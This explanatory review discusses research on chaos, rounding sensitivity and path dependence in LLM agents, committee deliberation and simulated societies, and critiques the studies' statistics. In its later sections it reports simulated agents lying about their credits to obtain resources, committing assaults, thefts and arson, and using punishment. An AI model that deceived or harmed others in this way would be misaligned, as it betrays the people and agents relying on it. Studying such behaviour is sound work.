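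Jones then tested whether chaos enlarges rounding errors by running the same loops twice and changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. In 64-bit arithmetic, the most probable tokens eventually differed between runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic loops separated at about the time predicted from their exponents. In BF16, almost all loops, including the repeating ones, separated within one or two steps. Rounding errors at that precision are so large that whether the loop is chaotic hardly matters.

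The text doesn't reliably show whether the loop that produced it was chaotic. In one series of tests, the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for 2,000 steps in 65 of 182 chaotic loops, even though the underlying probabilities never repeated.

It is much less clear that this matters for ordinary text, and Jones states that normal generation with a growing context is a different system. When Qwen2.5-7B used Soft Thinking, changing the batches altered 21% of its answers to a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2.3% when it wrote its reasoning with greedy decoding. The model also answered far fewer problems correctly with Soft Thinking, which may explain part of the gap. Three reasoning models that sampled ordinary tokens changed between 10% and 22% of their answers, but none of the 477 answers changed on problems that both runs finished within the length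 limits. Those problems may have been easier, and the runs could have differed along the way but reached the same answer.

### Greedy text must eventually repeat

There is a simple argument that ordinary greedy text can't be chaotic in the strict sense. Suppose a model with greedy decoding takes only the last $n$ tokens as input and runs on a server with repeatable arithmetic. If its vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible full contexts, and each always leads to the same next context. The model must therefore eventually return to an earlier context, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a context of three, there are only eight possible contexts, so the first repeat comes within eight steps.

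This rules out lasting sensitivity and also explains why the exponent $\lambda$ is so hard to measure. Its definition needs an arbitrarily small starting gap, but two different texts differ by at least one whole token. Jones makes the same argument about the averaging loop as its temperature approaches zero, where the loop feeds back a single token and can take only finitely many values.

One objection is that this argument applies to any computer program, including a weather simulation and the averaging loop itself, because computers round their numbers and so have finitely many states. Under the multiply-by-ten rule, for example, a computer that keeps six decimal digits reaches zero after six steps and stays there.

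In these cases, though, the program approximates a rule for continuous numbers, and that rule is chaotic. With twelve digits the computer can follow the multiply-by-ten rule for twelve steps, and with more digits it can follow it for as many steps as anyone likes. Greedy text doesn't approximate a continuous rule. More precise arithmetic makes the scores more accurate, but different texts still differ by at least one token. The argument therefore holds for greedy text but doesn't overturn the result for the averaging loop. However, the evidence for chaos in that loop is numerical. Jones has computer-assisted proofs for some of the repeating patterns but not for the chaotic ones.

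Other ways of running an agent do not meet the definition of chaos for different reasons. An agent that samples has no deterministic rule, unless one fixes the seed and counts the random number generator as part of the system. An agent that keeps its whole history has a context that keeps growing, so its motion is not bounded. If the software starts cutting old text, the number of possible contexts is finite again.

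The guaranteed repeat can be too far away to matter in practice. Jaca and colleagues used a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and gave it a context of 3,096 tokens, which allows about $10^{16{,}042}$ different contexts. A run may fall into a cycle much sooner, but the argument doesn't guarantee that this will happen before the agent finishes its task.

An averaging loop can run for a long time without repeating and still settle into a repeating pattern later. Jones took 384 of these loops that looked chaotic after 600 steps and ran them for up to 100,000. Of these, 65 settled into a repeating pattern, the slowest after 97,500 steps. A greedy agent's text would likewise repeat if the agent ran long enough, but if it stops after 5,000 tokens, running it may be the only way to find out what it will write.

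Tiny changes can lead an agent to a very different result even without chaos, but in text the difference doesn't grow at a steady rate as it does in the averaging loop. In that loop, an engineer who knows $\lambda$ and the size of the rounding errors can estimate how many steps two runs will stay close. For an agent that writes text, the time before two runs split depends on when the agent next meets a near tie, and the effect on the result depends on whether later steps use the token that changed. A tester has to measure both by running the agent many times.

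## Do committees of agents change their decision when the wording changes slightly?

In experiments with a small open model, harmless changes to the wording of a policy question often changed a committee's decision. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, asked whether discussion among agents evens out small differences or enlarges them. They have good evidence that the decision can depend on the wording, but their evidence that discussion enlarges the differences is weaker, because some of it would look the same even if discussion had no such effect.

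Each committee has five agents that discuss a question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios cover immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. In the health scenario, a national commission must choose among a single public insurer, a public plan alongside private ones, and a regulated market of several insurers. In every round, each agent writes an argument and gives its preference for each option as a number, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Agents that speak later read the earlier arguments. After the last round, the agents vote privately and the majority decides.

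Shimao and colleagues ran two experiments with these committees:

- **The wording experiment** used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a single graphics chip with greedy decoding. Exact reruns were identical, so only the wording of the scenario could cause a difference. Each scenario had 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine that changed only the formatting. The researchers checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.
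- **The rerun experiment** used commercial models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The wording stayed the same, and the researchers ran each committee about 20 times at temperature zero. Differences between these runs come from the serving computation.

### How far apart are two committees?

To compare runs, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences in each round. They then take the distance between the averages of every pair of runs, and average over all the pairs:

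$$D(t) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left\lVert \bar{p}_t^{(i)} - \bar{p}_t^{(j)} \right\rVert$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs and $\bar{p}_t^{(i)}$ is the average preference in run $i$ at round $t$. Committees with average preferences of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are about 0.14 apart. The maximum distance is about 1.41, which occurs when two committees are completely certain of different options.

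The researchers then fit a straight line to the logarithm of $D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20. A slope of 0.05 means the distance grows by about 5% per round. The slope resembles a Lyapunov exponent, but the researchers call it an index of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos in the strict sense.

The slope measures relative growth, so a distance that grows from 0.001 to 0.005 gives the same slope as one that grows from 0.1 to 0.5, though only the second is likely to affect a vote. The researchers therefore also look at decision fragility, or how often the final decision changes. For the reruns, they report a flip rate, the share of runs whose decision differs from the most common one. If 14 of 20 runs choose option A and six choose B, the flip rate is 30%.

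Committees with similar slopes can have very different flip rates. In the immigration scenario, committees without assigned roles had a slope of 0.032 at a temperature of 0.00001, and all 20 runs reached the same decision. Six differently worded runs of a committee with roles had a slope of 0.030, but two of the six chose a different option from the rest. The flip rate is the first thing to check when judging whether a committee's advice is dependable.

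### Twenty wordings of the same question

In the wording experiment, the distance between the 20 versions grew over the rounds in nearly all 12 scenarios, whether or not the agents had roles. The final decision often changed too. Decisions were most fragile in four scenarios: health, universal basic income versus its alternatives, carbon pricing, and how social media should rank posts. In the health scenario, the runs diverged even when the versions differed only in formatting.

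Only the wording differed between the runs, so wording alone changed the decisions of these committees. Their decisions were probably easier to change than usual, because Shimao and colleagues designed the options to be about equally attractive, and small changes have the most effect near a tie. Wording would probably be less likely to change the decision of a committee choosing between a good option and two bad ones.

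To test whether discussion makes the problem worse, the researchers also asked the same agents for a single independent judgement without discussion. These decisions were often less sensitive to wording, especially in the health, basic income and carbon pricing scenarios, although not in every case. The researchers conclude that different wordings cause some variation even without discussion, and that repeated discussion tends to increase it.

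This comparison is suggestive, but the two conditions differ in more than discussion. Over 20 rounds, five agents write 100 arguments, and each one could tip a near tie the other way. A single agent that reconsidered its own answer 20 times might become just as fragile. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on exam questions, and each copy then reconsidered its answer alone. Only 3,277 of 5,200 answers stayed the same, so 37% changed without any influence from the other copies. The model was already inconsistent on these questions, so the share would be lower on easier ones. A committee experiment needs the same kind of control, with agents that write for 20 rounds but can't read one another's arguments.

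### Reruns with commercial models

The rerun experiment tested four committee designs, which used one model or a mixture of models, with or without assigned roles. The table shows the slopes for the health scenario and the growth they imply from round 3 to round 20.

| Committee | Fitted slope | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
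| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

All four slopes are positive, and Shimao and colleagues describe positive values as a sign of exponential separation. But a straight line fitted to the logarithm of any growing distance has a positive slope, even if the growth is not exponential.

Suppose that in every round, each committee's preferences take a small random step that has nothing to do with its earlier steps. Mathematicians call this a random walk. No step enlarges an earlier one, but the runs still drift apart because the steps add up. Some steps cancel out, so the typical distance grows with the square root of time and not in proportion to it:

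$$D(t) = c\sqrt{t}, \qquad \ln D(t) = \ln c + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$$

The paper does not make this comparison, but the slope that its method would give for a random walk is easy to calculate. The rounds from 3 to 20 have an average of 11.5, so the least-squares slope is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=3}^{20}(t-11.5)\ln t}{\sum_{t=3}^{20}(t-11.5)^2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{49.3}{484.5} \approx 0.051$$

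Two of the four slopes in the health scenario, 0.0541 and 0.0519, are almost exactly what a random walk would give. The slope for one model without roles is less than half as large. Only the mixed committee without roles has a clearly higher slope, 0.0947, but exponential growth isn't needed to explain it. If each run moved at a constant speed in its own direction, the distance between runs would grow in proportion to time and the fitted slope would be about 0.10.

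The other scenarios look similar. The paper lists 24 slopes at temperature zero for single-model committees, covering all 12 scenarios with and without roles. Only three are above 0.051. Two are 0.0536 and 0.0541, and the third, for the immigration scenario with roles, is 0.0838.

A random walk is also a plausible description of these reruns, because the commercial service adds new noise to every message. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers, and found that GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts had a flip rate of 7.9% across repeated trials at temperature zero and 13.9% at temperature 1. In the first round of *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the five copies of GPT-4o received identical prompts at temperature zero and still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. If single answers vary this much, reruns of 100 successive arguments should drift apart even if the agents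 don't amplify the differences.

The comparison shows that a positive slope in the reruns is not by itself evidence of amplification, but it doesn't rule amplification out. Preferences have limits and agents respond to arguments, so a real committee is not exactly a random walk. Differences could also grow very quickly in the first two rounds and then level off. The fit starts at round 3, so it would miss this growth and give a slope near zero.

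### Two further tests that a random walk would pass

In the first of two more tests of the reruns in their supplement, Shimao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rounds within each run 2,000 times and refitted the slope each time. For the immigration scenario with roles, the real slope was far above almost all the shuffled ones ($p < 0.001$). This rules out the distance having no trend over time, but a random walk would also pass the test because it has such a trend too.

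The second test ran 30 continuations from each of five starting points in discussion, at a temperature of 0.7, and subtracted the initial distance between them from their average distance in later rounds. Continuations from the same point have an initial distance of zero, so the difference is positive as soon as any two of them differ, which is almost guaranteed with random sampling. The supplement nevertheless says that the positive result for all five starting points, 0.054 on average, "certifies" continued divergence.

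The supplement appears to preserve the argument of the paper's first version, from March 2026. It calls one agent the source of "chaotic amplification" and lists the health reruns as the data for the paper's first figure. In the revision, the first figure shows the wording experiment instead. The main text calls that experiment an "extension" and describes the reruns as weaker evidence of growth from small differences. The four slopes in the health scenario now mainly support the practical claim that committees at temperature zero are not repeatable. That claim holds up well because it doesn't depend on why the runs separate. In the immigration scenario with roles, nine of 20 identical requests at temperature zero did not end in the most common decision.

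That flip rate also makes it impossible to tell from the commercial models whether wording matters. The supplement describes a test with six phrasings of the immigration scenario, including a legalistic and a conversational one. Four led to option A and two to option B. But 45% of the reruns with the original wording departed from the most common decision, so a four-to-two split would be unsurprising even if phrasing had no effect.

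The researchers note that the six phrasings had a smaller slope than the reruns, 0.030 compared with 0.084, and infer that rewording disturbs the committee less than the servers' rounding errors do. I don't think the comparison supports this, because the reworded runs went through the same servers and so had the same rounding errors in addition to the change in wording.

### What the wording experiment leaves open

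The wording experiment is stronger evidence of amplification because no new noise enters after the runs start. Every later difference must come from the wording and the agents' responses to it, so a random walk driven by server noise can't explain why the runs separate.

Two other explanations remain possible. The first is that the altered wording affects the agents again in each round, if every request repeats the scenario text. The distance could then grow steadily even if the discussion doesn't amplify the initial difference. The context-window experiment in the previous section suggested something similar for a single model, since a nudge had no effect once it had left the window.

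Deterministic runs can also behave like random ones. When two discussions contain different text, their near ties fall in different places, and the outcomes may be as unrelated as two series of coin tosses. The distance would then grow roughly like a random walk, even though no step involves chance. If the growth were exponential instead, the logarithm of the distance would rise in a straight line with time rather than flatten out. Twenty rounds is a short series for telling the two apart, particularly because the distance can't exceed 1.41.

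Two of the three researchers later ran an experiment that deals with the first explanation. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, kept the wording of the health scenario the same and disturbed the committee only once. They used Qwen2.5-7B again, without roles:

1. They replayed a discussion and checked that it matched the original token for token.
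2. They picked tokens where the top two scores were close, and others where the top token had a large lead.
3. At one of these tokens, they added a nudge to the model's internal state near its final layer. The nudges ranged from a thousandth of the state's size to its full size.
4. They let the model continue and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens.

Nudges changed the text in 604 of 5,120 tests when the top tokens were nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 when the top token had a large lead. Excluding the two largest nudge sizes, the counts were 142 of 3,840 and none of 1,920. Nudges chosen to reduce the top token's lead changed the text in 43% of tests, while equally large nudges in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%. So in committees, as in the single models described earlier, whether a small change alters the text depends mostly on how close the top tokens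 are to a tie.

The researchers then let the committee finish its discussion after 15 of these changes. The text stayed different in all 15 cases, and in four the committee's preferences or decision also changed. Three of those four ended with a different final decision, so a single changed token can change what the committee decides, even without further intervention.

Three out of 15 does not estimate how often this happens in practice, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected the 15 cases from changes that had already altered the text. Their main tests also come from only five agent turns, and the largest nudges are far bigger than ordinary rounding errors. They repeated the first part of the test on five other scenarios and on a smaller version of the same model and got similar results, but they did not repeat the part that followed the discussion to its end. They also say they have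 not compared the committee with a single agent, so it is still unknown whether a group enlarges these changes more than one agent writing the same amount of text.

No independent group seems to have repeated either committee experiment. The evidence that rewording changes decisions even without server noise comes from one small model. The scenarios also have no correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether fragile committees make worse decisions than stable ones.

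### Roles, the chair and memory

A committee's design affects how much its runs differ. In the committees with roles, one agent chairs the group and helps it towards a reasoned consensus. The other four are assigned to defend overall welfare, individual rights, equity and security.

In the immigration scenario, roles clearly made GPT-4.1-mini committees less repeatable. Shimao and colleagues tested eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7. With roles, the flip rate was between 40% and 55% at all eight. Without roles, it was 5% at one temperature and zero at the others. The agents without roles always reached a majority in the first round, so there was little left to decide in the discussion. Roles also raised the slope at temperature zero for each of the four other models tested: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3.

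This doesn't hold for every subject. Across the 12 scenarios with GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, roles raised the slope in six and lowered it in six. The slopes are also imprecise. With roles, the immigration committee's slope was 0.088 at temperature 0.00001 and 0.040 at 0.0001, although both settings are practically greedy decoding. A gap of 0.03 between two designs in one scenario, such as that between health committees with and without roles, could therefore be due to chance.

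Mixing models had the largest effect in the health scenario, where it raised the slope from 0.0221 to 0.0947 when the agents had no roles. Adding roles to the mixed committee lowered the slope to 0.0519. The effects of the two kinds of diversity evidently aren't additive, so the researchers warn against a simple rule that more diverse committees are less stable.

To find out which role was responsible, they removed one mandate at a time. The agent stayed in the committee and kept stating its preferences, but had no special instructions. These are the results for the immigration scenario at temperature zero:

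| Mandate removed | Fitted slope | Flip rate | Median rounds to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0838 | 45% | 2 |
| Chair | 0.0304 | 0% | 16 |
| Equity | 0.0413 | 25% | 2 |
| Welfare | 0.0680 | 30% | 2 |
| Rights | 0.0711 | 50% | 2 |
| Security | 0.0822 | 45% | 2 |

Without the chair's mandate, all 20 runs reached the same decision, but the committee typically took 16 rounds to form a majority instead of two. The chair also changed its preferred option about 2.8 times per run, while each of the other four agents averaged less than one change. A likely explanation is that the advocates keep to their mandates and the chair holds the deciding vote, so a small difference in the arguments can change the chair's vote and with it the decision. The paper doesn't test this, but one could by counting how often the chair's vote was decisive. Removing the chair's mandate also had the largest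 effect in the health scenario. It lowered the slope in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was weaker in the other three.

Shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments also lowered the slope. Reducing the memory depth from 15 to 3 lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, and reducing it to 1 did so in both scenarios tested. If memory had no effect, the slope would still fall in all four scenarios by chance one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

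Shimao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents enlarge small differences by reusing earlier arguments. A random walk would explain it equally well, because its runs drift apart as the lasting effects of each step add up. If the agents forget old steps, the distance between runs stops growing, whether or not the agents were amplifying differences. Both explanations support giving agents a shorter memory, but this may also make a committee forget good arguments, which the experiment did not measure.

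### Committees that hardly move

In other experiments, discussion changed answers much less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, debated 50 opinion questions on politics and society. Members ended with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of cases.

Qian also told members to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply, which changed the tone of the discussion but apparently had little effect on the decision. Members reported strong agreement with the other member in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet they switched options in only about 5% of turns in the two-member debates.

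This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The four advocates in the immigration committees also rarely changed their minds, and most of the instability was associated with the chair. Qian's committees had no chair, and their debates did not test rewording. A different wording could still change the members' first answers, which they would then defend. But if members nearly always keep their first answers, discussion can do little to enlarge a difference caused by wording, and a single round of independent votes would show most of the sensitivity.

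*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) comes closer to testing harmless changes directly. It compared two kinds of change in groups of agents playing economic games. Changing what the agents were told altered their behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while presenting the same information differently did so in 8 of 71. Some of those eight effects were severe, and the paper's first example is swapping the order in which the two possible actions appear.

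The low figure of eight of 71 in the games doesn't contradict the fragile decisions in the wording experiment, because the two studies measure different things. The games test whether a change shifts a group's behaviour across repeated runs, so they would usually miss a very small shift. The wording experiment runs each version once with greedy decoding, where the same small shift can reverse a close decision.

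There is also evidence that communication can make agents steadier. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In some games, the players could send each other one sentence before each move. At a temperature of 0.8, these messages made average cooperation change more smoothly over the rounds in 17 of 24 combinations of model and setting. Qwen2.5-7B, the model from the wording experiment, was among those that benefited most.

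At temperature zero, messages made behaviour smoother in 11 of the 24 combinations and less smooth in two. In one of those two, where the instructions described the game as a social situation, messages moved Falcon 3 7B from perfectly smooth behaviour to large swings.

However, Lore and Heydari measure how far the average cooperation in each round departs from a smooth curve, not how much the runs differ from each other. If every pair of players alternated between cooperation and betrayal in the same way, the runs would be identical but would count as very unstable. Conversely, if half the committees in a policy experiment moved smoothly to option A and the other half to option B, they would count as stable despite reaching different decisions. Lore and Heydari's results therefore don't conflict with the fragile decisions in the wording experiment, and they don't show that letting agents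 talk would prevent such fragility.

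## Do repeated runs of a simulated society end in the same place?

Some simulated societies end in much the same state every time, while others settle into opposite states despite starting with identical instructions. When five groups of Claude agents played a donation game for ten generations, three groups learned to cooperate and two did not. One possible cause is path dependence, in which later steps reinforce early chance events until those events determine the outcome.

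### An urn with one red and one blue ball

The standard example of path dependence is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3.

In every run, the share of red balls settles, and after 1,000 draws one more ball can change it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But different runs settle on different shares, and every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After just two draws, the urn is already equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. The probability of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the same goes for blue, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

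If the urn holds $r$ red balls out of $n$, the expected share of red after the next draw is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1}+\frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1}=\frac{r}{n}$$

At any point in the run, the expected share of red balls later on equals the current share. It is 1/2 before the first draw and rises to 2/3 if that draw is red. Red then has a 3/4 chance of ending up in the majority. Later draws matter much less. If 50 of the 101 balls are red before the hundredth draw, drawing another red one raises the expected final share only from 49.5% to 50%.

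Without the extra balls, the draws would be like coin tosses, and the share of red draws would approach 1/2 in every run. The extra balls give the early draws a lasting effect on that share. The urn depends on chance at every step, so it is random rather than chaotic.

A single run of the urn is misleading because the share of red hardly changes after the first few hundred draws. An observer might conclude that the rules lead to that share, but the next run could settle at a different one. The final share is fairly easy to predict soon after a run starts, but not before.

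### Debate as an urn

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, propose a model of debate among agents that works much like the urn. Each agent has a number for every possible answer, like the number of balls of each colour. It picks an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. It then looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and for each one adds 1 to that answer's number.

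Choi and colleagues prove that if all agents start with the same beliefs and see all the answers, their expected belief in the correct answer stays the same however long they debate. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but these movements cancel out on average. They describe this result as closely related to the Pólya urn.

The first round matters more when the agents start with fewer balls. Suppose five agents choose between two answers and four pick A in the first round. If each agent began with one ball for each answer, its belief in A rises from 50% to 5/7, or 71%. If it began with 50 for each, its belief rises only to 54/105, or 51%. In this model, path dependence is therefore strongest when agents are unsure and easily swayed.

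To test the theory, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, debate questions from seven sets. The agents' average accuracy stayed mostly flat over the rounds, as the theory predicts. An exception was Qwen2.5-7B on formal logic, where accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.40.

Flat accuracy is weak evidence for an urn model, because accuracy would also stay flat if no agent ever changed its answer. Another of their experiments rules this out. When they stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 0.50 to 0.68, which could not happen if agents never changed their answers.

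The results therefore fit an urn model, but they don't show path dependence directly. Showing it would require repeating the debate on a single question many times and checking whether the group settles on different answers. The song-recommendation groups in *Herding and Runaway Cascades* provide more direct evidence, since their final favourites depended on early chance events. The urn model also leaves out the arguments that real agents read from one another, and a good argument from one agent may outweigh four votes given without reasons.

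### The donor game

An early result on whole societies comes from Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They had groups of 12 agents play a game in which everyone gains if everyone is generous, but each agent gains more by keeping its own resources. A generation works as follows:

1. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy and receives 10 units of a resource.
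2. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents. One is the donor and gives up as much as it likes, and the other receives twice that amount. The roles swap in the next round.
3. Donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. No pair meets twice, so an agent can't repay a favour directly and has to rely on reputation.
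4. The richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own.

Vallinder and Hughes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o separately. They ran the game five times with each model at a temperature of 0.8, and each run lasted ten generations.

Small differences in generosity have a large effect because donations compound. If every donor gives away everything in every round, the average agent ends a generation with 30,720 units. If every donor gives 44% of its holdings, the average is about 238 units, and at 54% it is about 554. That increase of ten percentage points more than doubles the final resources, even before a new generation learns from the old one.

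The five GPT-4o runs all ended alike, with resources declining slightly over the generations. Gemini's runs varied a lot, and several improved before cooperation collapsed. Three of Claude's five runs developed cooperation. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society will end in mutual selfishness if its initial generosity is below some threshold, which in this game would be somewhere between 47% and 50%. But even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failed runs were also the two that started out least generous.

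Even if the link is real, it may not be a threshold. In an urn, an early lead only raises the odds of ending up ahead, and five runs are too few to distinguish the two. An experimenter could write the first generation's strategies by hand so that the average donation is 40%, 45%, 50% or 55%, and run each version many times. If there is a threshold, the success rate would jump from almost zero to almost one instead of rising gradually. At the paper's price of $10.21 per Claude run, 50 runs would have cost about $510.

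The collapses in the Gemini runs are also a reason to doubt that the donor game works like an urn, where a late reversal becomes less and less likely because each draw has less effect than the one before. Half the agents in the donor game are new in every generation, and a few selfish newcomers may be able to exploit a generous group at any time, even if cooperation was successful early on.

Vallinder and Hughes describe the differences between Claude's runs as sensitive dependence on initial conditions. But all five runs had the same instructions, and the first strategies differed mainly because the model sampled its text at a temperature of 0.8. Those strategies then served as the initial conditions for later generations. The program also kept sampling new strategies and donations throughout, so some of the difference between runs may have arisen later.

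In another version of the simulation, where donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's, more of the Claude runs improved substantially, though they still varied a lot. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters, compared with 0.06% for Claude agents, and left their groups much poorer.

The claim in the paper's discussion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities" is too strong, because Claude failed to do so in two of the five runs without punishment. The graph of average results makes the claim look better supported than it is, since the three successful runs raise the average in every generation and the failures are visible only in the graph of separate runs.

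### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put newer models into a much more complex society. Each of their five simulated towns had ten agents with roles such as scientist, mediator and resource strategist. The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, including web search, voting, punching and arson. A proposal became law if 70% of the agents supported it.

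Agents also had an energy level that fell constantly, and they died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by presenting their achievements to the others and winning their votes. They could also ask for credits or steal them. Agents were told that violence was criminal and theft illegal, but they had working tools for both.

In each of four towns, a different model ran all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of all four models. All the towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources, and each run lasted 15 days. The crime figures in the table come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures come from the paper.

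| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back, and all ten agents were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but didn't do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week.

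The crime figure for Claude's town understates its agents' misconduct because the table covers only successful assaults, thefts and arson, not lies. The researchers compared what agents said about their credits with their actual balances and found 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none left and would shut down.

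### Why the crime counts differ

Published counts of the crimes vary, mostly for simple reasons. Fortune (2026) gives 183 crimes for the Grok town in its text and rounds this to 180 in its headline. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a report in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, breaks the 183 down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 acts of arson. It also counts 37 articles in Claude's constitution because it includes the five that were there at the start.

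The paper also reports higher counts from a language model that checked all 70,489 logged actions for violations. It flagged 1,018 in the Gemini town, 600 in the mixed town, 414 in the Grok town, 29 in the Claude town and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town. These counts include failed attempts, lies and cases where an agent only mentioned a crime, so they are not comparable with the figures in the table.

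The exact number of crimes in the mixed town is unreliable. Emergence AI gives 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by an agent called Flora, while the paper's description of the same town says Flora committed 56. The breakdown also seems to count an act of intimidation as a crime, although the paper's definition doesn't include intimidation. Under every count, the Gemini town has the most crimes, followed by the mixed town and then the Grok town, but the Grok town reached its total in only about four days.

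### Did the model cause the outcome?

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times" and that the general behaviour was consistent, although the numbers varied. They don't say how many runs they did, and they report only one representative run for each town. The strength of the claim that the model determined the outcome depends almost entirely on the runs they didn't report.

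In the donor game, two of Vallinder and Hughes's five Claude runs failed. If they had published one representative run, they would probably have picked a successful one, and readers would not know about the failures. If they had run the game only once, they might have reported that Claude agents can't cooperate.

"Consistent" is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents survived and how many crimes they committed in each unpublished run, because the researchers themselves chose each town's label from a list of descriptions. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", which their list defines as a town whose population is intact, but all ten of its agents died. By their own definitions, the label should have been "collapse". If labels are applied this loosely, two quite different runs could receive the same one.

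Still, I think the model probably explains much of the difference between the most extreme towns. Ten Claude agents lived together for 15 days with no assaults, while ten Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days. Chance seems unlikely to produce such a gap if the other runs were even roughly similar. Path dependence isn't needed to explain the GPT-5-mini result either. If each agent tends to neglect its own energy, the town will die out in nearly every run, however the agents interact.

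The results are much less clear for the mixed town, where three agents used Gemini 3 Flash. Flora committed 114 of the crimes in the breakdown, Mira 102 and Anchor only three. The paper reports that violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's. Akkil and colleagues argue that violations follow the model and not the role, but here the same model behaved very differently within one town. Anchor committed the fewest crimes of the three even though its role told it to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. Chance encounters early in the run are one possible explanation, but only repeated runs could show whether Flora commits arson every time.

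The towns also differed in their settings and prompts. Each model ran at its vendor's default temperature and context length, and the prompt told each agent which model it was running on. The experiment therefore compares models together with their default settings, which the researchers could separate by running each model at several temperatures.

All five towns also used the same wording, so the results may not hold for other instructions. The prompt told agents that they could gain influence by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", including punching, and then that violence was criminal. Small differences in how models respond to these two statements may lead to large differences in behavior. Even harmless rewordings changed decisions in the committee experiments, and this prompt is far from neutral. Removing the suggestion about dominance might greatly reduce crime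 in the Gemini and Grok towns.

### Tipping points and attractors

Akkil and colleagues found that the towns were clearly different within the first week and suggest that early observations could predict how a long run will end. Such predictions could be useful to operators, but they don't show that the model fixed the outcome in advance. An urn also becomes predictable early, even though its first draws are random. If the first punch in the Grok town started a cycle of revenge, the outcome could have been clear by the second day even if that punch happened by chance.

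The researchers could test this by saving a town's complete state on the second day, then continuing some runs with the original model and others with a different one. The model would matter more than the early events if Claude agents inherited the Grok town's grudges and empty accounts and still made peace, and less if they kept fighting. Restarting the Grok town from the beginning 20 times would also show whether it ever avoids the first fight.

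The paper also says that the towns "cluster" at a small number of attractors. But an attractor is a state that many different starts lead to, and the towns all had the same start. The researchers also gave each of the five towns a different label, so no two clustered together. The unpublished runs might show that each model has its own typical end state, which would be closer to an attractor. The researchers would still have to vary the starting conditions to show that different starts lead to that state.

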